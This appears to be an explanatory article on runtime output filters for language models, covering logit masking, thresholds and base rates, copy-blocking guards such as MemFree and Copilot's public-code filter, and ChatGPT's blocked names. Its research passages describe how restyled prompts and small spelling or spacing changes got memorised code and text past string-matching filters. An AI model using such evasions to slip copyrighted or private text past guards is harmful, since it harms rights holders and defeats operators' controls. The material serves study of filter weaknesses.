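# Runtime output filters for language models: how they work and where they fail

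## How a guard acts on a language model's output

A runtime output filter, or guard, checks what a language model writes while people are using it, and can change the text, stop it or hold it back. Guards are separate from the model's training. Training can teach a model to refuse some requests, such as how to make a nerve agent, but a guard works whether or not the model has learned to refuse. Many developers use both because a trained model still answers some prompts it should refuse.

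*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026), a theoretical paper on what such filters can guarantee, identifies the common kinds: lists of banned phrases, classifiers that recognise harmful content, second models that judge the first one's output and, for models that call tools or run code, monitors that inspect each action and can stop the run. Some of these are a few lines of code, and others are large language models. All of them let through some text they should stop and stop some they should let through. Language models generate text in small pieces, and how a filter works depends on this.

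### How a model picks the next token

The pieces are tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them. At every step the model takes in all the text so far, the user's request included, and computes one raw number for each token in the vocabulary. That number is the token's logit. A higher logit means a likelier token, but logits are not probabilities: they can be negative, and they don't add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

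pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, exp(z) is e (about 2.718) to the power z, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

Given the text "For a pet she chose a", a toy model with a three-token vocabulary assigns a logit of 2 to "dog", 1 to "cat" and 0 to "newt". The exponentials of these logits are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by that sum gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

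The software then picks a token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token every time. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "newt" comes up about once in eleven tries. Two settings usually adjust the draw. Temperature is a number that divides all the logits before the softmax, and top-p keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a total probability of, say, 0.9. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates the difference with the prompt "Once upon a time". Greedy decoding continues with a young girl in a small village, while sampling at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9 produces rivers that run backwards. The software adds the chosen token to the text and the model computes new logits, repeating until the chosen token is a marker that ends the answer.

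### Masking and rescaling

A guard can intervene after the model computes the logits and before a token is picked. The bluntest intervention is masking, which sets a token's probability to zero. The software sets the token's logit to minus infinity, whose exponential is zero, and the softmax distributes the lost probability among the remaining tokens. If "dog" is masked, "cat" rises to 0.73 and "newt" to 0.27. A formal grammar, a list of words, or a lookup in a compact record of stored text, such as a Bloom filter, can determine which tokens to mask at each step.

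*Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) points out that masking a token guarantees the model won't output it, whereas prompting, further training or reweighting only makes the token less likely.

Masking provides this guarantee but also raises the probability of the remaining tokens. *(G)I-DLE* (2025) describes this effect in terms of the probability left over after masking, which the softmax now divides by. In the pet example, about a third is left over, so "cat" and "newt" each become three times as likely as before. If the model had put 99% on the masked token, the remaining tokens would each become a hundred times as likely, and the text would continue with a word that originally had a probability of at most 1%.

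A subtler problem is that masking one step at a time does not in general produce the texts the model would have written had it followed the rule from the start (*Attention Meets Reachability*, 2026). Suppose a model opens with word A 60% of the time and word B 40% of the time, and that it follows A with a banned token 99% of the time but never does so after B. The mask doesn't change the opening, because neither A nor B is banned. So 60% of answers still start with A, then continue in a way the model gave only a 1% chance. If the developer instead let the model write freely and discarded every answer containing a banned token, only about 1.5% of the remaining answers would start with A.

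Rescaling raises or lowers a token's probability without forbidding any token. Subtracting 2 from the logit of "dog" changes the three probabilities to 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21, so "dog" still appears about one time in five. (Subtracting 2 divides a token's odds by e², about 7.4, whatever the other logits are.) A larger penalty makes the word rarer, and *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models* (2025) treats masking as an infinite penalty. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) reviews methods that lower the probability of tokens likely to lead to toxic text. Many of these methods use a second model to identify those tokens.

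Multiplying a token's logit by 0.5 can lower or raise its probability, depending on whether the logit is positive or negative. Multiplying all three logits by 0.5 is the same as setting the temperature to 2. It flattens the distribution but keeps the order, so "dog" is still the most likely token, while the probability of "newt" doubles. Multiplying only the logit of "dog" by 0.5 lowers its probability from 0.67 to 0.42. But suppose the model had produced the logits −1, −2 and −3. The softmax would give the same 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, because adding a constant to every logit (here −3) doesn't change the probabilities. Halving the logit of "dog" would then raise it from −1 to −0.5, and its probability would rise to 0.77.

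| Change | Logits | dog | cat | newt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Mask "dog" | −∞, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Subtract 2 from "dog" | 0, 1, 0 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| Multiply all by 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Multiply "dog" by 0.5 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| Subtract 3 from all, then multiply "dog" by 0.5 | −0.5, −2, −3 | 0.77 | 0.17 | 0.06 |

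Multiplying a logit by 0.5 moves it halfway to zero, which raises it if it is negative. Zero has no special meaning on the logit scale, so whether this "penalty" lowers or raises a logit depends on where the model's logits happen to lie.

Real software has had this bug. Hollows (2026), in *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*, studied the setting that discourages a model from repeating itself. This setting is not a safety guard, but it uses the same arithmetic. An early version divided the logit of every token already in the text, whatever its sign, until someone reported the problem in 2019. (The formula in *MAGA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting machine-written text, still has this form.) The accepted fix divides positive logits and multiplies negative ones, so the penalty always lowers the logit, but its size still depends on where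 zero falls, which is arbitrary. Hollows ran five models twice at a routine penalty of 1.3, once with 5 added to every logit and once with 5 subtracted, which should make no difference. Between 58% and 96% of the greedily chosen tokens changed. (Texts stay different once they diverge, so that figure mostly reflects how early they diverged.) With a penalty that subtracts instead of multiplying, no tokens changed in 40,000 positions per model. A guard should therefore subtract, or at least convert the logits to log-probabilities first.

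### Guards outside token selection

Masking and rescaling require access to the logits, so only whoever runs the model can use these methods. Other guards work on text the model has already generated, and they differ in how much of it they collect before acting.

Chat services usually show an answer while the model is still writing it, so some guards check the text as it streams. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two ways to do this in Amazon's Bedrock service. In synchronous mode, the guard holds back each chunk of text until it has scanned it, which adds delay. In asynchronous mode, the user gets each chunk immediately while the guard scans it in the background. If the scan finds a problem, the guard blocks the text that follows, but the user may already have read the harmful part. Repeated checks also make a guard more likely to stop a harmless answer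 by mistake, because the small chance of error on each check adds up over a long text.

Other guards run only after the model has finished its answer. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) says that most production systems use one filter on the prompt and another on the response, each requiring its own run of a guard model. It argues that an external filter has no access to what happens inside the model, and that the attack has already succeeded by the time the filter checks the response. The first objection is fair, and is why some newer guards use probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal activations. The second is too strong for a chatbot, because the filter can still withhold an answer that nobody has received yet.

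The last place a guard can act is the app that displays the text. The *Sensitive Content Stream Filter*, an add-on for the website-building system Drupal, hides anything between two configurable markers in the stream and shows a safe message in its place. Sites can use it to hide the model's reasoning from readers. The model still generates the hidden text, because the filter only changes what appears on the screen.

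A guard outside token selection can stop an answer, replace it, or fall back, which means sending the request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), whose guard checks requests before the model answers, also lists less noticeable options: log the request, route it elsewhere, or escalate it. These actions differ a good deal in how much they annoy a user who did nothing wrong, which affects how strict a guard should be.

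### Scores and thresholds

Most of these guards depend on a classifier, a model that scores how likely a text is to be harmful. The guard acts when the score passes a threshold.

The guard in *OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025), for example, is itself a language model whose first output token is either "safe" or "unsafe". The software applies a softmax to the logits of just those two tokens to get the probability of "unsafe". The guard flags the text when that probability is at least τ, a threshold the operator chooses; Wang and Li suggest 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. If the logit for "safe" is 0.5 higher than the one for "unsafe", the probability of "unsafe" is about 0.38, so a guard set at 0.3 flags the text and a guard set at 0.5 doesn't. Some products offer a few severity levels instead of a continuous threshold. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, its system grades text as safe,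 low, medium or high in each of four harm categories and by default filters text graded medium or high.

A false positive is harmless text on which the guard acts, and a false negative is harmful text that it lets through. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested a range of models on the same 1,400 or so items, half of them harmful, and found that overall accuracy reveals little about the mix of these errors. When asked to moderate, the general-purpose model Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% and missed 54%.

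A common threshold is 0.5. Saglam and Kalogerias stop rewriting a text once its toxicity score is below 0.5, and they cite earlier work in which that cutoff agreed with human raters 88% of the time. This cutoff treats a text as toxic when it is more likely toxic than not, which is sensible only if flagging harmless text is as bad as missing toxic text.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, set out the general answer: take whichever action has the lower expected cost. Let p be the probability that a text is harmful, C_FP the cost of a wrong block and C_FN the cost of a miss, and say that correct decisions cost nothing. Blocking is a mistake only if the text is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Letting the text through is a mistake only if it is harmful, so that costs p × C_FN. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

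(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

and collecting the terms in p gives the rule: block when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss and a wrong block are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the threshold drops to 0.01, and the guard should block even some text that is almost certainly fine. Elkan gives the example of a bank that can rationally decline a large credit card payment even though it is most likely legitimate. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) applies the same formula to computer security alarms.

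The choice of action affects the threshold through C_FP, the penalty for a wrong flag. If a guard falls back to a weaker model instead of refusing, and a wrong flag therefore does a tenth of the harm, the threshold in the last example drops from 0.01 to about 0.001 (assuming the fallback prevents the harm as well as a refusal would). *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026), which deals with planted documents in AI search systems, adds a third penalty for passing a case to an adjudicator. Without it, escalating every case would minimize the total penalty. The paper also calls the ratio of the two error penalties "a governance input", which seems right, because no formula supplies the penalty for helping someone build a weapon.

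The rule also requires p to be a true probability, and raw scores often aren't. All six general-purpose models in Hu's test were overconfident. Dividing each model's logits by a single fitted number, between 2.7 and 9.0, cut the calibration error (the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy) by a factor of 2.8 to 6. This correction changed no decisions in Hu's test, because the cutoff was in effect 0.5 and the division never moves a score across 0.5. At a threshold of 0.01, it could change many decisions.

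### When harm is rare

Calibration also holds only for a particular mix of traffic. Developers often train and test classifiers on sets where harmful text is common, but it is rare in use. Elkan's correction multiplies the odds from the score by the odds of harm in use, then divides by the odds of harm in the training set. It assumes that harmful texts look the same in both places and that harmless texts do too. Suppose a classifier trained on a set that was half harmful gives a text a score of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. In traffic where one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, the true odds are 9 to 9,999, a probability of 0.09%. To block at a true probability of 1%, a developer has to set the threshold on that classifier's raw score at about 0.99.

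When harmful exchanges are rare, most of a guard's flags can be false even if its error rates are low. Suppose 100 of a million exchanges are harmful, and a guard catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It correctly flags 95 exchanges and wrongly flags about 1,000, so about 91% of its roughly 1,095 flags are false.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this point about software that detects break-ins, and concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor. The same is true of the guard here, since catching all 100 harmful exchanges would add five correct flags, while halving the false positive rate would remove 500 wrong ones. Axelsson worried that operators who find that most alarms are false will soon ignore them all.

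Tests on sets with an artificially high share of harmful text can hide how often a guard's flags are wrong in real use. *Baszta* (2026), a paper on a safety classifier for Polish, cites an earlier comparison of three guards on real user traffic, where a few percent of the input was harmful and 11.4%, 31.6% and 77.7% of the guards' flags were correct. *Baszta*'s own comparison used sets that were 43.7% and 100% harmful, and the paper warns that the ranking of systems does not carry over from one setting to the other. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) calculates how much more accurate a detector must be as attacks get rarer. If 1% of interactions are attacks, a defence that stops 90% of them and disturbs 1% of innocent users is right 47.6% of the time when it steps in. If attacks are ten times rarer, it can disturb only 0.1% of innocent users to be right about as often. One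 remedy the paper suggests is to check only at high-stakes moments, where attacks make up a larger share of what the guard examines.

However, a threshold can produce many false flags without being too strict. In the million exchanges above, the guard prevents 95 misses but raises 1,000 false flags, so it is better than no guard if a miss is at least 10.5 times as bad as a false flag. A miss is obviously that bad when the output helps with a biological weapon, but it might not be when the output contains a swear word.

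### What no threshold catches

Adjusting the threshold helps only if the score responds to the harm in question. Suppose a guard acts at 0.5 and a threatening letter scores 0.45. This is a threshold error, because a lower threshold would have caught the letter, though with some extra false positives. Now suppose the classifier was trained to recognise violence, hate and sexual content, and the model outputs a private person's home address. If the address scores 0.02, the same as a cake recipe, a threshold low enough to catch it would also catch the recipe and most other text.

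A coverage gap is a kind of output, or a channel, that the guard's test does not reach. Because the score does not measure what falls in the gap, no threshold can catch it except one that blocks everything. Closing the gap requires a different score or another guard.

In Hu's test, ShieldGemma, a dedicated guard model, missed 50.2% of the harmful items. Its policy covers only four types of harm, and it missed most of the harmful items from BeaverTails, a benchmark that sorts harm into 14 categories. More generally, *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) argues that moderation models can have incomplete coverage because they work from fixed lists of categories and finite sets of labelled examples, especially for nuanced harm, implicit bias and languages other than English.

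An operator's settings can also leave gaps. AWS warns that Bedrock's asynchronous mode does not support masking sensitive information, so an operator who switches to it to save time loses that check. Wang and Li let the operator deliberately turn off categories for each request, as a creative-writing site might do for political content. Token masks leave gaps too, since a mask on "dog" does not block "hound".

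The two failures look alike from the outside because both produce misses. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) audited the labels that the social network Bluesky puts on its users' posts, which are mostly human writing but pose the same kind of problem. The researchers agreed with 83.7% of the labels, but in a random sample of 1,000 posts they judged 4.5 times as many to be harmful as the service had labelled. Cautious thresholds could explain that gap, as could kinds of harm that the service cannot detect, or stricter judges. Distinguishing the first two explanations requires the scores of the missed items. Lowering the threshold will help if those scores cluster just below it, but will mostly add false positives if they are spread out like the scores of harmless text.

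## Masking copied text: MemFree decoding and GitHub Copilot

Language models can reproduce parts of their training data word for word, especially text that occurs there many times. Some of that text is private or copyrighted, so several companies have added guards against copying to their products. A computer can detect verbatim copying by checking whether two strings are identical, without a classifier or a score. In *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built a guard that makes this check almost perfectly, to show how much copying it still lets through.

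The obvious way to block copied text is to let the model finish its answer, compare the answer with the training data, and have the model try again if they match. Ippolito and colleagues call this retroactive censoring and point out two weaknesses. A model that assigns very high probability to a memorised passage will write it again on every attempt, so the user gets no answer. And an answer that starts as a copy but then diverges from the source doesn't match as a whole, so the filter misses the copied part. Their own design, MemFree decoding, checks each token before adding it to the text.

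### Checking one token at a time

MemFree bans runs of n tokens that occur in the training data. At each step, the software

1. takes the model's candidate for the next token and adds it to the last n − 1 tokens, which gives a run of n tokens;
2. looks up that run in a record of runs from the training data;
3. masks the candidate if the run is in the record;
4. picks again from the remaining tokens, until a candidate passes.

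It only has to look up the run that ends in the new token, because it checked the earlier ones at earlier steps.

Suppose that n is 4, that tokens are whole words, and that the record holds every four-word run from Dickens's "It was the best of times, it was the worst of times". A model that has memorised the line writes "It was the" and then picks "best". That would complete a stored run, so the software masks "best" and the model writes its second choice, say "finest". The next three words pass whatever they are, because every four-word run that ends in one of them contains "finest". If they are "of times, it", then "was" would complete another stored run, so the software masks it too. The model might end up with "It was the finest of times, it seemed the worst of days". No four-word run in that sentence is in the record, but readers would still recognise the original.

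### The Bloom filter

Ippolito and colleagues tested MemFree on GPT-Neo, a family of open models trained on the Pile, a public collection of 825 GB of text. Searching that much text at every token would be far too slow, so MemFree uses a Bloom filter, which can only test whether an item is in a set.

A Bloom filter consists of a long row of bits, all 0 at the start, and a few hash functions. A hash function turns any string into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same string. To store a run, the software feeds it to each hash function, treats the results as positions in the row and sets the bits there to 1. To look up a run, it computes the positions the same way and checks whether all those bits are 1.

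A Bloom filter never misses a stored run, because storing the run set all of its bits to 1 and nothing sets a bit back to 0. It can, however, report a run that nobody stored, if other runs happen to have set all of the same bits. The chance of such a false positive depends on how crowded the row is. For N runs and a false positive rate of p, the filter needs

m = −N ln p / (ln 2)²

bits. At a rate of 1%, which is what MemFree used, that comes to about 9.6 bits per run, however long the runs are.

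To save more space, the filter held only the 10-token runs that occur at least ten times in the Pile, since models mostly memorise text that repeats. It took up 1.6 GB, enough for about 1.3 billion runs at 9.6 bits each. Storing every 10-token run would have taken 40.5 GB. Looking up 10,000 runs took about 50 milliseconds on one processor core.

Because MemFree makes a lookup at every token, a 1% error rate gives a 39% chance of at least one false alarm over 50 tokens (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Each false alarm does little harm, since the model uses its next choice instead. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% would make the filter only 50% larger.

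### How long a run to ban

If n is too small, the guard bans ordinary phrases. If it is too large, short copies get through, and the number of distinct runs to store can grow. Ippolito and colleagues chose 10 by judgement after looking at what it blocked. They call this a cautious choice, and it blocks some harmless text, such as the sentence about the quick brown fox and the word "supercalifragilisticexpialidocious", which takes at least ten tokens.

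They also checked how often the reference answers of common benchmarks contain a run of text that the filter flags. A model using MemFree could never give such an answer exactly. In a set of summaries of US bills and a set of restaurant descriptions, 89% of the answers contained at least one flagged run. For the restaurant descriptions, only 1.0% of all runs were flagged, which is the Bloom filter's own error rate, so nearly all of these must have been false positives that a larger filter would remove. For the bills, 3.0% of runs were flagged, including some from the names of Acts, so about two thirds of the flagged runs were probably real matches.

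Other languages pose a problem that a bigger filter would not solve. In a Russian set, 43% of all runs were hits. GPT-Neo's vocabulary is based on English, so a common Russian word can take several tokens, and a run of ten tokens may be only a short phrase. The same n is therefore a much stricter rule in Russian than in English.

### What the test found

The test used four GPT-Neo models, with 125 million to 6 billion parameters. The researchers gave each model 50 tokens of a passage from the Pile and compared the next 50 tokens it wrote with the original. The largest model reproduced more than 12,000 passages exactly without MemFree and four with it. Those four occur fewer than ten times in the Pile, so they were not in the filter.

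MemFree is close to perfect by that count. Ippolito and colleagues also measured similarity with BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 based on the short runs of words that two texts share. Similarity rose with model size when the models ran without a guard, but MemFree kept it around 0.6 for all four. That is a reduction, but still high given that the researchers counted anything above 0.75 as a near copy. Many texts stayed close to the original because the model had only changed some spelling, punctuation or spacing, or replaced "and" with "&". In 0.16% of cases, the text was noticeably closer to the original with the guard than without it.

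The Dickens example shows why this happens. After one forced change, the next nine runs all contain the changed token, so the model can copy nine tokens before the mask can act again, unless there is a false positive. A 50-token passage can therefore get through with five changes, which leave 90% of it intact. Most of the texts in the test needed fewer than five. When a model has memorised a passage, the most likely token left after masking is often a slight variant of the banned one. The same passage is then still the likely continuation, so the model keeps reproducing it.

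### Strings and content

MemFree does guarantee that no run in the record will appear in the output. But this guarantee only covers strings, while an author or a person with a private address cares about content, which many different strings can carry.

A filter can't store every near copy of a passage because there are too many. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, calculate that with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has more than a trillion versions that differ from it in at most two tokens. Most of them are nonsense, but string matching can't identify the ones a reader would take for the original. A looser test needs a cutoff for how similar is too similar. Ippolito and colleagues were wary of using their own cutoff of 0.75 as a guard, because it might flag a good deal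 of text that is not copied. They also expected that however the definition was revised, people would find another kind of near copy that it leaves out.

Near copies are common even when no filter pushes the model towards them. In the 2022 tests, counting them as much as doubled the measured memorisation. Those tests checked whether the single text produced by greedy decoding matched the passage. Cooper and colleagues have since improved on this method by calculating how likely the model is to write the passage when sampling from the 40 likeliest tokens at each step. They count a passage as extractable if that probability is at least one in 1,000. For near copies, which they define as up to five token edits in 50, they search for the most probable continuations and add up the probabilities of those that are close enough. This gives a lower bound because the search can miss some near copies.

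In a sample of Wikipedia text from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open model, the older method of exact matching under greedy decoding counts 0.61% of passages as extractable. Allowing for sampling raises this to 1.42%, and also counting near copies raises it to at least 2.57%. The older method therefore misses at least three quarters of the passages a user could extract.

The problem grows with the size of the model. *The Great Gatsby* had 76 passages that could be extracted only as near copies from the smallest Llama 2 model, and 1,606 from the largest. For 1,289 of those 1,606, the chance of an exact copy was zero. In one example, the near copy differed from the book by a space after a dash, and the model produced it about 78% of the time. A filter that looked only for the exact tokens would miss that copy.

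### Copilot's public-code filter

The best-known filter of this kind is in GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. GitHub added the filter in June 2022. According to GitHub's *Preview* (2022), it let developers block suggestions of 150 or more characters that match public code, ignoring whitespace. The filter checks a complete suggestion together with the code around it, rather than masking tokens, and hides the suggestion if it finds a match.

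Ippolito and colleagues tested the filter that year. When they prompted Copilot with the original opening of a famous function from the video game Quake, the filter stopped it from completing the function. But when the prompt led Copilot to write in a superficially different style, it produced the whole function and the filter didn't block it. Even when the researchers prompted Copilot with unmodified, widely duplicated text, it sometimes continued with the memorised text but changed a capital, a space or a few characters, which was enough to avoid a match.

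Models that write English showed the same ability. One version of GPT-3 continued 30 of 42 open-source licences almost verbatim from their original openings, and still continued between 13 and 25 of them when the openings were superficially reformatted. The continuations kept the altered format, so a filter that checks for exact matches would have missed them.

Those tests examined the 2022 version of Copilot, which ran on a single OpenAI model, Codex. GitHub now says that with the setting on "Block", Copilot withholds a suggestion if it finds "a match, or a near match" in public code, again over about 150 characters. The documentation does not define a near match. In *Establishing trust in using GitHub Copilot*, GitHub's Ryan Salva says the filter blocks a suggestion when 65 or more lexemes (the smallest meaningful pieces of code, such as a name or an operator) match. Comparing lexemes should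 let the filter ignore differences in spacing, but it would not by itself catch a copy with renamed variables.

The filter searches for matches in an index of all public repositories on GitHub, which GitHub refreshes every few months. The index doesn't cover private repositories or code published elsewhere. It can also miss code that its owner deleted before GitHub built the current index, even though a model may have learned that code earlier. A shorter match length would not close these gaps.

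Copilot's coding agent, which works in the background and can write whole changes to a project by itself, leaves a larger gap. *Demystifying GitHub Copilot Security Controls* (jorgebalderas, 2025), a post on a Microsoft blog, noted that duplicate detection did not apply to the agent. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026) announced a partial fix in February. The agent's session logs now highlight matching code and link to the source. But the agent does not support blocking, so matching code still goes through even if a company has set its policy to "Block", and someone has to read the logs to find it.

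GitHub now also shows the source to programmers who choose to allow matches. They can see the matching code, the file it appears in and any licence found there. GitHub says that under 1% of suggestions typically match public code, and many of those matches must be harmless. For example, GitHub suggests testing the feature by having Copilot write FizzBuzz, a beginner's exercise with many near-identical public solutions. Blocking that match would protect nobody, whereas a link to the source is little trouble for the programmer and lets them follow any licence.

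The filter also has a legal use, because a rule about matching code is easy to write into a contract, even if it misses some copying. Salva says that GitHub will defend business customers against copyright claims over unmodified suggestions if the customers have turned blocking on. GitHub later extended this protection to customers who allow matches and comply with the licences it shows them.

Other companies sell similar checks. Microsoft's Azure service flags more than 11 words of a song's lyrics and more than 200 characters from a news article, whether verbatim or "substantially similar". It also checks code, but its code index stops at April 6, 2023, so it misses code published since. Google's Gemini models can stop mid-answer with the code RECITATION, which Google Cloud's *FinishReason* explains as a response "flagged for unauthorized citations". A text match cannot show who owns the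 text or has permission to use it. In *FinishReason::RECITATION issue wtih my own content via API*, Halas, a website owner, reported that Gemini stopped this way while translating their own articles, and that all the sources it cited were pages on their own site.

*Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) showed that a filter that checks outputs against the training data can also leak information about that data, because a blocked output suggests that the text was in it.

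### Rewriting the copied parts

Later researchers have mostly treated MemFree as a baseline to improve on. *SCOPE* (2025), which controls copying through the model's internal representations, notes that paraphrases and minor edits can get past MemFree. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement*, keep the Bloom filter but drop the masking. Their system, BloomScrub, lets the model finish its answer and then looks for quotations. If one is too long, it asks a second model to reword the quoted parts, then checks again. If a long quotation remains after a set number of rounds, the system can refuse to answer.

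BloomScrub's filter stores runs of 25 characters and ignores differences in case, spacing and punctuation, so the space after a dash in *Gatsby* would not prevent a match. When several overlapping runs in a row match, the software joins them into one longer quotation. This also catches some passages that the model has assembled from shorter quotations.

The researchers tested BloomScrub on two sets of news articles. They first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the articles so that it would copy far more than a normal model. Without a guard, about 20% of its answers contained a quotation of more than 100 characters, compared with at most 0.1% with BloomScrub. The table gives the results for New York Times articles first and CNN and Daily Mail articles second. Another model graded relevance from 1 to 5, and the last column shows how well the system answered questions about facts in the articles.

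| Guard | Longest overlap with the original (characters) | Relevance | Answers to factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 542 / 314 | 3.0 / 3.5 | 47.9% / 27.7% |
| MemFree | 73 / 164 | 2.8 / 3.4 | 45.0% / 25.8% |
| BloomScrub | 54 / 50 | 2.9 / 3.3 | 47.8% / 27.7% |
| BloomScrub with refusals | 41 / 42 | 2.6 / 3.1 | not reported |

BloomScrub copies less than MemFree and preserves facts better, probably because it can rewrite a whole sentence, while MemFree can only swap a token. It takes more compute, since each round of rewriting requires another pass through a language model. It also needs the complete answer before it starts, so a chat service could not show the text as the model writes it.

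The word "certified" in the title applies only to the version that refuses. Without refusals, 10.9% of the answers about Times articles and 5.6% of the others still had a quotation of more than 50 characters, so ruling out such quotations means refusing roughly that share of answers. Zhang and colleagues found that many of the remaining quotations contained long names that a rewriting model should not change, such as that of the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, so some of these refusals would be pointless. The guarantee again covers only strings, though a rewritten answer is usually further from the original than one that MemFree has patched.

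### Staying close to a model that never saw the text

Another approach needs no record of protected text at all. He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, run two models side by side. The "risky" one is a strong model that may have memorised copyrighted books. The "safe" one is a small model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. At each step, the software mixes their probabilities for the next token:

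p ∝ p_safe^w × p_risky^(1−w)

The weight w lies between 0 and 1, and the software makes it as small as it can while keeping the mixture within a set distance of the safe model. This distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which takes the logarithm of the ratio between the mixture's probability for each token and the safe model's, and averages it using the mixture's probabilities. In ordinary prose the two models roughly agree, so w can be near 0 and the mixture stays close to the strong model. In a memorised passage, the strong model gives a token a probability near 1 while the safe model gives it a low one. This raises the divergence, so the software increases w and the mixture moves towards the safe model. The method doesn't rely on matching strings, so changing a comma does not help copied text get through.

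The user sets a per-token divergence budget. Any unused budget carries over to later tokens. If the strong model seems to have memorised the prompt, the answer starts with a budget deficit, because copying tends to begin early. He et al. prove that the total divergence never exceeds the overall budget.

That guarantee is weak unless the budget is small. Suppose the safe model gives each token of a 50-token passage at the start of an answer a probability of 5%. Leaving aside any debt from the prompt, a budget of 0.1 per token limits the chance of an exact copy to about 3%. A budget of 1 limits it to about a third, and a budget of 3 doesn't limit it at all. The tests used budgets from 0.1 to 20, so over much of that range the test results support the method more than the proof does.

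The researchers had the models continue passages from 16 copyrighted novels and looked for settings that removed at least 75% of the difference in copying between the strong model and the safe one. With Llama 3.1 70B as the strong model and a safe model of 1.8 billion parameters, Anchored Decoding reached that level with a fluency of 4.0 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for MemFree. In a separate test on biographies, 53% of Anchored Decoding's claims were correct, compared with 37% of MemFree's. MemFree never reached the 75% level in the other five pairs of models, though it was at some disadvantage because its record held only one retrieved passage per prompt instead of the whole training set. The safe model alone got 9% of its claims right, so most of the mixture's knowledge came from the strong model.

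Anchored Decoding made the strong model about 1.1 times slower, while MemFree had no measurable effect on speed. Obtaining the safe model is a larger burden than the slowdown. The researchers trained their own on 169.5 billion tokens of openly licensed text, partly because the basic method needs two models with the same vocabulary. A second version works on bytes, so the two models can have different vocabularies.

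All six main measures of copying count shared words or characters, so they would find little copying if a model retold a novel scene by scene in new sentences. Zhang and colleagues say that guaranteeing protection against this kind of copying is an open problem.

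## Filters in the app: ChatGPT's blocked names and DeepSeek's withdrawn answers

A company that runs a chatbot can also put a filter in the app or website, outside the model. Companies rarely describe these filters, so outsiders tend to learn about them from odd behaviour on screen. In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped whenever it was about to write certain people's names. Two months later, users of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek watched it write answers about the Tiananmen Square massacre and then delete them. The evidence comes from news reports, brief statements by OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, and one study that recorded what DeepSeek's servers sent.

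### The names ChatGPT would not write

The first blocked name people noticed was David Mayer. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024), when users asked who he was, ChatGPT started to answer, then erased the text and showed "I'm unable to produce a response". Users soon found five more names that had the same effect.

| Name | Who he is | Known background |
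|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood | Australian mayor | Threatened to sue OpenAI for defamation |
| Jonathan Turley | Law professor and Fox News contributor | Complained publicly about a false claim, but did not sue |
| Guido Scorza | Italian data protection expert | Apparently asked OpenAI to delete his data under EU privacy law |
| Jonathan Zittrain | Harvard law professor | None; he says he made no request |
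| David Faber | CNBC news anchor | None |
| David Mayer | Many people | A mistake, according to OpenAI |

OpenAI first said only that ChatGPT might withhold some information about people to protect their privacy. It later said that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged" the name David Mayer and kept it out of responses. That implies the tool was meant to keep names out of responses, and that only this use of it was an error. ChatGPT could write "David Mayer" again by early December, but The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that the other five names still stopped its responses. OpenAI told The New York Times that it did not comment on individual cases (*Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?*).

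Hood's case has the clearest legal background. ChatGPT had listed him among those found guilty in a bribery case involving a subsidiary of Australia's central bank. His lawyers said he had reported the bribes, according to Fortune (2023). The dispute ended in April 2023, when OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) suggests that the name filter may date from then.

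ChatGPT had also invented a sexual harassment allegation against Turley, citing a Washington Post article that did not exist. In 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'*, Turley said that he had not filed a lawsuit and that OpenAI had never contacted him. Filing a lawsuit did not guarantee that a name would be blocked, though. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI for defamation in 2023, and ChatGPT still wrote his name when Ars Technica tested it.

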